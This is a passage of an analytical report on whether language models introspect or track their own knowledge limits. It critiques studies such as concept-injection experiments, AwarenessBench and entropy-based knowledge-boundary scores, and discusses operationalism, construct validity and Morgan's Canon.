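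Both models predict lower average confidence after errors than after right answers, even for the same stimulus. In the first-order model, this happens because x tends to be closer to zero when the choice is wrong. The rats' behaviour and an AUROC above 0.5 fit either model. So do M-ratios below 1, like those Servajean and Servajean measured, which could result from noisy reports in a first-order system or from poor separate evidence in a second-order one.

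For a language model, a confidence below 50% in its own answer to a two-option question would be more informative, but the researcher would have to rule out some easy ways of producing it. If the model gives Lund 40% and Uppsala 60%, it can still output "Lund" through random sampling, and the original probabilities are then enough to mark the answer as doubtful. Always selecting the most probable answer avoids this problem. Evidence that arrives after the choice can also reveal an error without any second-order process, and Fleming and Daw treat this as a separate model. A language model might gain such evidence when it processes its own answer, especially if it then writes out more reasoning.

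Even a system that passed these checks might not have a second-order representation in the philosophical sense. The quantity y is evidence about a chemist's birthplace, so it could be just a second estimate of the town. The 84% figure comes closer to what Singh and colleagues require, because it describes the reliability of the system's own choices. A researcher could test whether the system uses such a figure by adding noise to x until choices are right only 60% of the time. If y is still −1.5 and the system accounts for the noise, its confidence in Lund should fall from 21% to about 7%. A system that gives the choice a fixed weight would stay at 21%.

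### What evidence about mechanism adds

Researchers can record and change every step of a network's reasoning, which they can't do with a dolphin's. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), used this access to study how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. They trace detection to a two-stage circuit. Many "evidence carrier" features, which differ between concepts, respond to injected vectors soon after the point of injection. These features suppress a common set of "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Identifying the concept depends largely on separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's behavioural results.

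The study also counts against the simplest explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". If one direction were responsible, steering from concept A towards concept B and steering from B towards A should never both trigger detection. Both did for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected.

Detection appears to develop in training after the model has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the open model OLMo, detection became selective only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Some of this later training also seems to hide the ability. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate at one strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A "no" from a chat model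 is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal signal.

This evidence supports a more elaborate mechanism than one number crossing one threshold, but it doesn't show that any part of the circuit represents the model's processing. A burglar alarm can also have different sensors for doors, windows and movement that all switch off the same "all clear" light, without any part of the alarm representing its own processing.

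*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by asking models where an injection had occurred. The prompt listed ten labelled words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. Three open models gave the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing, although the test used only concepts that had proved easiest to locate. The text was the same in every case and the researchers read only the first token of the answer, so the models could not have worked out the position from the prompt or from their own replies.

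Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between tokens. The researchers found a small group of them that affects whether the model reports any position. One or two heads in a later layer help select the position, and making those heads attend to a different word often changed the reported position. When the researchers restored the earlier group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even if the later heads still carried the location.

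Zou and colleagues see anomaly detection as a possible form of introspection, not an alternative to it. They argue that, by Lindsey's criteria, detecting an internal change is introspective as long as the report depends on the change and doesn't translate it directly into an answer. Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, so the two teams could agree on how the whole circuit works and still disagree about whether it counts as introspection.

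Singh and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would favour a second-order reading, though none would be conclusive. For a model that declines questions about chemists when a signal is low, they would look like this:

- **The signal generalizes in line with its supposed content.** If it means "my information about this is poor", it should also be low for melting points and battles about which the model has learned little.
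- **Other processes use it as information about the model's own state.** The same signal should make the model hedge, search or check its work, as well as decline.
- **It comes apart from the cue that normally triggers it.** If the usual cue is an unfamiliar name, the signal should still be low for a chemist whose name appeared often in training but whose birthplace never did.

They connect this to a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks what calling something a representation adds to an explanation that already treats it as a reliable link in a causal chain. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature, but we can explain how the thermostat works without saying that the strip represents anything.

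Experiments on missing knowledge have tested parts of this list. Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" direction generalized across several kinds of entity, and the signal that Kumaran and colleagues patched affects at least one later process, the rating of confidence. But the missing-knowledge direction that Itai and colleagues found also affected abstention that had other causes. This fits a signal meaning "decline" at least as well as one meaning "I lack this information".

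## Whether the words used presuppose a human-like self

Few experiments test whether a signal represents the system's own state, but many papers describe their results in words that imply it does. A researcher measures how often a model's refusals, confidence or hidden states agree with its errors, and calls the result "self-awareness" or "knowing what it knows". Readers then conclude that the model has some view of itself, although the experiment could have had the same result if it had none. Machines may be able to have a self-model, but these terms imply one that the experiment didn't test for.

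Citations can spread the term "self-knowledge" further. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of how training leads models to deny inner experience, lists Kadavath and colleagues' work on P(IK) under the heading "LLM Self-Knowledge Is Real and Measurable". It concludes from this and similar work that models have genuine access to information about their own states. But Kadavath and colleagues trained their model to predict its own success, and it may have mostly learned which questions are hard for any model.

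### Two scores called self-awareness

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 15 tasks grouped under metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. One of the self-awareness tasks concerns the knowledge boundary. The model answers a difficult question, then is shown the same question in a separate conversation and asked to say yes or no to whether it can solve it. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model answers correctly and says "yes", or answers incorrectly and says "no". According to the paper, a model that recognizes its boundary "must maintain a minimal self-model of its competence and uncertainty".

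The task doesn't require a human-like self. It combines 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond with 255 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers chose these sets because models tend to be confident on the first but not on the second. Suppose a model gets 158 of the first set right and 25 of the second, and says "yes" to any question that looks like the first set and "no" to any that looks like the second. Its replies match its results in 158 + 230 = 388 of the 453 cases, so its score is 86. Yet within each set it gives the same reply whether its answer is right or wrong.

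The score also has no proper correction for guessing. A model that chose "yes" or "no" by flipping a coin would score 50 on average, whatever its accuracy, but the paper gives the random baseline as 20.2. The researchers gave a smaller set of questions to people. That set had 15 questions from this task, each run five times, and nearly all the models' self-awareness scores on it are exact multiples of 1/75, so those scores appear to come from this task alone. Twelve of the 18 models scored below 50.

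The paper concludes that most models are well behind people in self-awareness. But the people were high-school students, doctoral students and engineers, and the questions were for experts. Someone who always guessed among the four options and always said "no" would have scored about 75, higher than any of the models.

The paper defines awareness modestly, as the capacity to represent and use information about a target, and it recommends telling the public that current models are not conscious. But "self-model" can have an equally modest meaning or a much more ambitious one. If it means any state that varies with the model's competence, then a rule that answers "no" to questions in a certain style has a self-model, and the paper's statement is true but uninformative. If it means a representation of the model as having certain abilities, the task provides no evidence of one.

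Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use "self-awareness" for something even further from a self. They compare several methods of deciding whether a model can answer a question. They score each method's "overall self-awareness" as the average of its accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions it correctly marks as unknown. Their own method computes the entropy of the model's response from its token probabilities and compares it with a threshold. On a question set called KUQ, the two rates for this method were 61.4% and 78.2%, for a self-awareness score of 69.8.

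The model does not compare the entropy with the threshold, so this score describes a rule the researchers applied to its output. A rule that marked every question as unknown would get 0% and 100%, for a self-awareness score of 50.

Entropy may also reflect the length of an answer rather than missing knowledge. Wang and Lu used entropy to generate new questions on both sides of the boundary. A question about which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War had an entropy of about 27, while one about the challenges telemedicine might face had an entropy of about 206. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the entropy at a single position can't exceed about 16 bits, so these figures are presumably sums over the whole answer. The telemedicine question would then score high partly because it calls for a long answer, and the model might still answer it well.

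### Operationalism and construct validity

A researcher could answer the objection by saying that "self-awareness" in her paper means only the score. This is operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in 1927. He wrote that we mean by any concept "nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that he faced the problem in his own laboratory. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and all the existing gauges failed, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant at levels nobody could measure.

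Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a room with a ruler, but the distance to the moon by timing light. He held that, strictly speaking, these are two concepts and should have two names, but he allowed a single name for convenience if the two procedures gave the same number wherever both could be used.

This report's general definition of sensitivity is operational and doesn't refer to a self, so the objection that the word presupposes a human-like self doesn't apply. The drawback is that the definition splits one concept into several, since a probe's AUROC, a delegation rate and a stated confidence measure different things. A developer who learns that a model did well on one of these measures can't infer that it will delegate the right questions in her product.

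Bridgman allowed measures that agree to share a name, but this doesn't help much because the measures often disagree. For example, success in one of Ackerman's two games did not correlate with success in the other. Matching numbers are also not enough to justify a shared name. *Operationism again*, an essay on Bridgman's ideas, gives the example of a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around their belly that both read 37. To explain why two measures should agree, a researcher needs some idea of what they both measure.

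This again raises the question of construct validity. To check it, a researcher works out what else should be true if the test measures the intended property. For example, scores on related tests should correlate, and scores on unrelated tests should not.

*AwarenessBench* does poorly on this check. The other self-awareness tasks test whether a model says that it needs three meals a day, whether it recognizes its own writing, and whether it answers consistently when asked questions such as what its favourite ice cream flavour is. Ten replies of "vanilla" would score 1 for consistency, and five replies each of two flavours would score 0.5. Across models, this consistency score correlates negatively with scores on most of the benchmark's other tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that training may have focused less on such abilities. Alternatively, the self-awareness tasks may not measure a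 single property, in which case their average has no clear meaning.

The metacognition score has similar problems. One of its three parts is 1 minus the expected calibration error, so System A, which reported 60% confidence in every answer, would get full marks on that part. Another part is a questionnaire designed for people, and the researchers treat higher self-ratings as evidence of stronger metacognition.

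The objection also returns when a researcher tests construct validity, because she has to say which property she intended to measure. If it is self-awareness, she needs a theory of the self to predict what else a self-aware system would do, and the human case is the obvious source for one. The LessWrong post *Introspection in LLMs* openly assumes that introspection means the same thing in humans, animals and AI, even if they implement it differently. That assumption makes it reasonable to borrow controls from animal research, but it also makes the human case the standard for what counts as introspection.

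Testing for a narrower property, such as whether a model detects missing information, avoids most of the difficulty. A researcher can predict, without any theory of the self, that the measured signal should fall when she withholds a fact from training, and that it should identify the questions on which a search would help. She still has to rule out other explanations. Park and colleagues list several specific to language models, including the prompt template, shortcuts peculiar to a benchmark and surface features of the language.

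### What introspection requires

Researchers can also keep the psychological word but define it so that it doesn't require a human-like self. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They apply this definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

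In the first example, they asked a model for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They conclude that the model was probably imitating how people describe their writing, so this was not introspection.

The second example concerns sampling temperature, a setting T that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. It changes each token's probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/T). If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, while a temperature of 1.5 changes them to about 52%, 33% and 16%. Unlikely tokens therefore appear more often at higher temperatures. The model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from its style whether the temperature was high or low. Its judgement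 was sometimes right. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement. They point out that, on some accounts, people also learn about their own minds by applying the theory of mind they use on others.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) replies with an example in which an experimenter takes a woman's temperature while she sleeps. When she wakes up, she reads the thermometer and correctly says that she has a fever. The causal definition counts this as introspection.

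Song and colleagues also repeated the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models given the same prompt and sentence. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *Looking Inward* provides some evidence that models can have such an advantage. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behaviour better than a second model did, but only on simple tasks.

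The choice of definition matters for limits as well as for temperature. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could estimate its uncertainty by writing several answers to a question and reporting how similar they are. This would count as introspection by their definition, and it could be accurate and useful. But anyone with access to the model could do the same thing with the same amount of computation, so it would not count by the stricter definition.

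Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that lightweight accounts of introspection are too permissive. She gives the example of a smart heating system in which thermostats monitor each room, adjust to one another and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors its own states and uses the information to control what it does, but it does not introspect. Defenders of a lightweight account could reply that a thermostat's states are not mental states. She answers that, on such an account, a person whose mental states happened to correlate closely with the thermostats' states could introspect by looking at her phone.

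She also argues that introspection takes time and therefore needs a subject that persists. In a conversation with a language model, only the written record persists, and the model rereads it at each turn. This is a reason not to call a model an introspecting subject, but it doesn't affect most of the measurements in this report. A probe can detect from a single hidden state that a model lacks information about a chemist, whether or not anything persists until the next question.

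For readers who would accept a subject that exists only for a moment, Zakharova adds the condition that the subject cannot mistake someone else's state for its own. A person who feels hungry may be wrong about the hunger, but it makes no sense for her to wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. A model that judges its temperature from a paragraph could easily mistake another model's temperature for its own, because another model might have written the paragraph.

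This argument works well against judgements based on text, but less well against signals in a hidden state, which normally come from the model's own processing of the question. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues created an error of this kind by patching hidden states from one question into another, which changed the model's confidence rating. But the philosopher Gareth Evans, whom Zakharova also discusses, would say that the patched signal comes from the wrong source and so does not show that the ordinary signal is open to the same mistake.

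Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may really introspect. They reject five objections:

- Training data provides no direct route to self-knowledge.
- A model's knowledge is static, but mental states change.
- Reinforcement learning distorts what models report about themselves.
- Models deny having inner experience.
- Models only mimic language and don't understand it.

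The experiment that removed Gemma's refusal direction suggests that the denials are weak evidence. Cappelen and Dever also suggest that models could introspect more reliably than people, because their skill with patterns may give them better theories of mind. This might make their self-reports more accurate, but it would not make them private. If a model learns about its own states by applying a good theory to its behaviour, another model with the same theory and transcript should do equally well.

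Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "introspection" rather than about the models. Comșa, Shanahan and their critics could agree that temperature influences the model's report, that another model could make the same judgement, and that the experiment provides no evidence of a lasting subject. A paper can state these findings separately without deciding whether they count as introspection.

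### Morgan's Canon and the human standard

Many researchers follow Morgan's Canon when explaining animal behaviour. This rule, from the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, forbids appealing to a higher psychological process if one lower on the scale of evolution and development can explain the behaviour. For the yes-or-no task in *AwarenessBench*, it would favour the explanation that models respond to how hard a question looks over the explanation that they assess their own knowledge.

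*Interpretations without justification* (Mercado, 2016) reviews the arguments about this rule. The philosopher Tobias Starzak objects that, whichever scale one uses, there is no reason to think explanations at the lower end are better. Others defend the rule because it encourages careful interpretation and guards against anthropomorphism, but Mercado finds no evidence that it has these benefits. Starzak would prefer the explanation with the most evidence. Mercado doubts that this would settle many disputes, because the results of animal experiments usually fit several explanations about equally well.

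The Canon is even harder to apply to language models, which have no place on a scale of psychological evolution, so it isn't always clear which explanation is the lower one. For example, a short table of a model's past scores by subject, like the one in the MIRROR benchmark's prompts, is a basic self-model because it represents the model's abilities. It is also much simpler than a network that can judge the difficulty of any question from its wording.

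Starzak's alternative suits language models better than animals, because researchers can change a model's hidden state, control its training text and compare it with an outside predictor. They have good reason to test explanations based on public cues first, because such cues have already explained many results that looked like self-knowledge. That reason is empirical, so it no longer holds if a private signal predicts failure better than public cues do.

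Mercado also warns that the Canon could lead researchers to underestimate nonhumans. One way researchers can do so is by holding nonhumans to a standard that people don't meet, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. In experiments on "choice blindness", for example, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs. Many then gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. A researcher who denies that a model has any metacognition because it relies on public cues should be prepared to deny it in many human cases too.

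A fairer approach is to give people the same test. Moran and Whiting compared each model's yes-or-no replies with the average reply of many models, and a researcher could similarly compare a person's replies with the average of other people's. If people predicted their own success better than the average did and models didn't, that would be a real difference between them. If neither did, the result would be no reason to single out machines, although the models would still be relying on public cues rather than a private signal.

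### One result in four wordings

Wang and Lu report that entropy had the highest self-awareness score of the methods they compared on KUQ. To illustrate how much a choice of words adds, the table restates this result as a claim of tracking, use, privacy or self-representation, with the evidence each wording needs.

| Claim | Wording | Evidence needed | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | "The entropy rule had 61.4% accuracy on answerable questions and marked 78.2% of unanswerable ones as unknown." | Both rates, measured on questions not used to set the threshold | Both rates |
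| Use | "The model declines questions because it is uncertain." | Refusals change when researchers alter the internal state behind the entropy but not the question, and change less after random alterations of the same size | No intervention |
| Privacy | "The model's entropy carries information about its likely failure that an outside observer lacks." | Entropy improves on a prediction from the question's text, the answer's length and another model's results | No comparison with an outside predictor |
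| Self-representation | "The model represents its own information as poor." | The signal generalizes to other kinds of missing information, guides several other processes and comes apart from its usual cue, though even this would not be conclusive | No test |

The study supports only the tracking claim, and even that needs a check on answer length, because "unknown" may mean only "likely to get a long answer". The published figures are slight evidence against the claim of use. When Wang and Lu used the uncertainty that models expressed in words, they detected only 15.9% of the unanswerable questions in KUQ. Whatever raised the entropy therefore seems to have had little effect on what the models said about their uncertainty.

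The subject of the sentence changes from "the entropy rule" in the first row to "the model" in the second, and that change needs experimental support. If researchers steered the internal state and the refusals changed with it, they could accurately write that the model uses its uncertainty to decide when to decline, and they still would not need the word "self".
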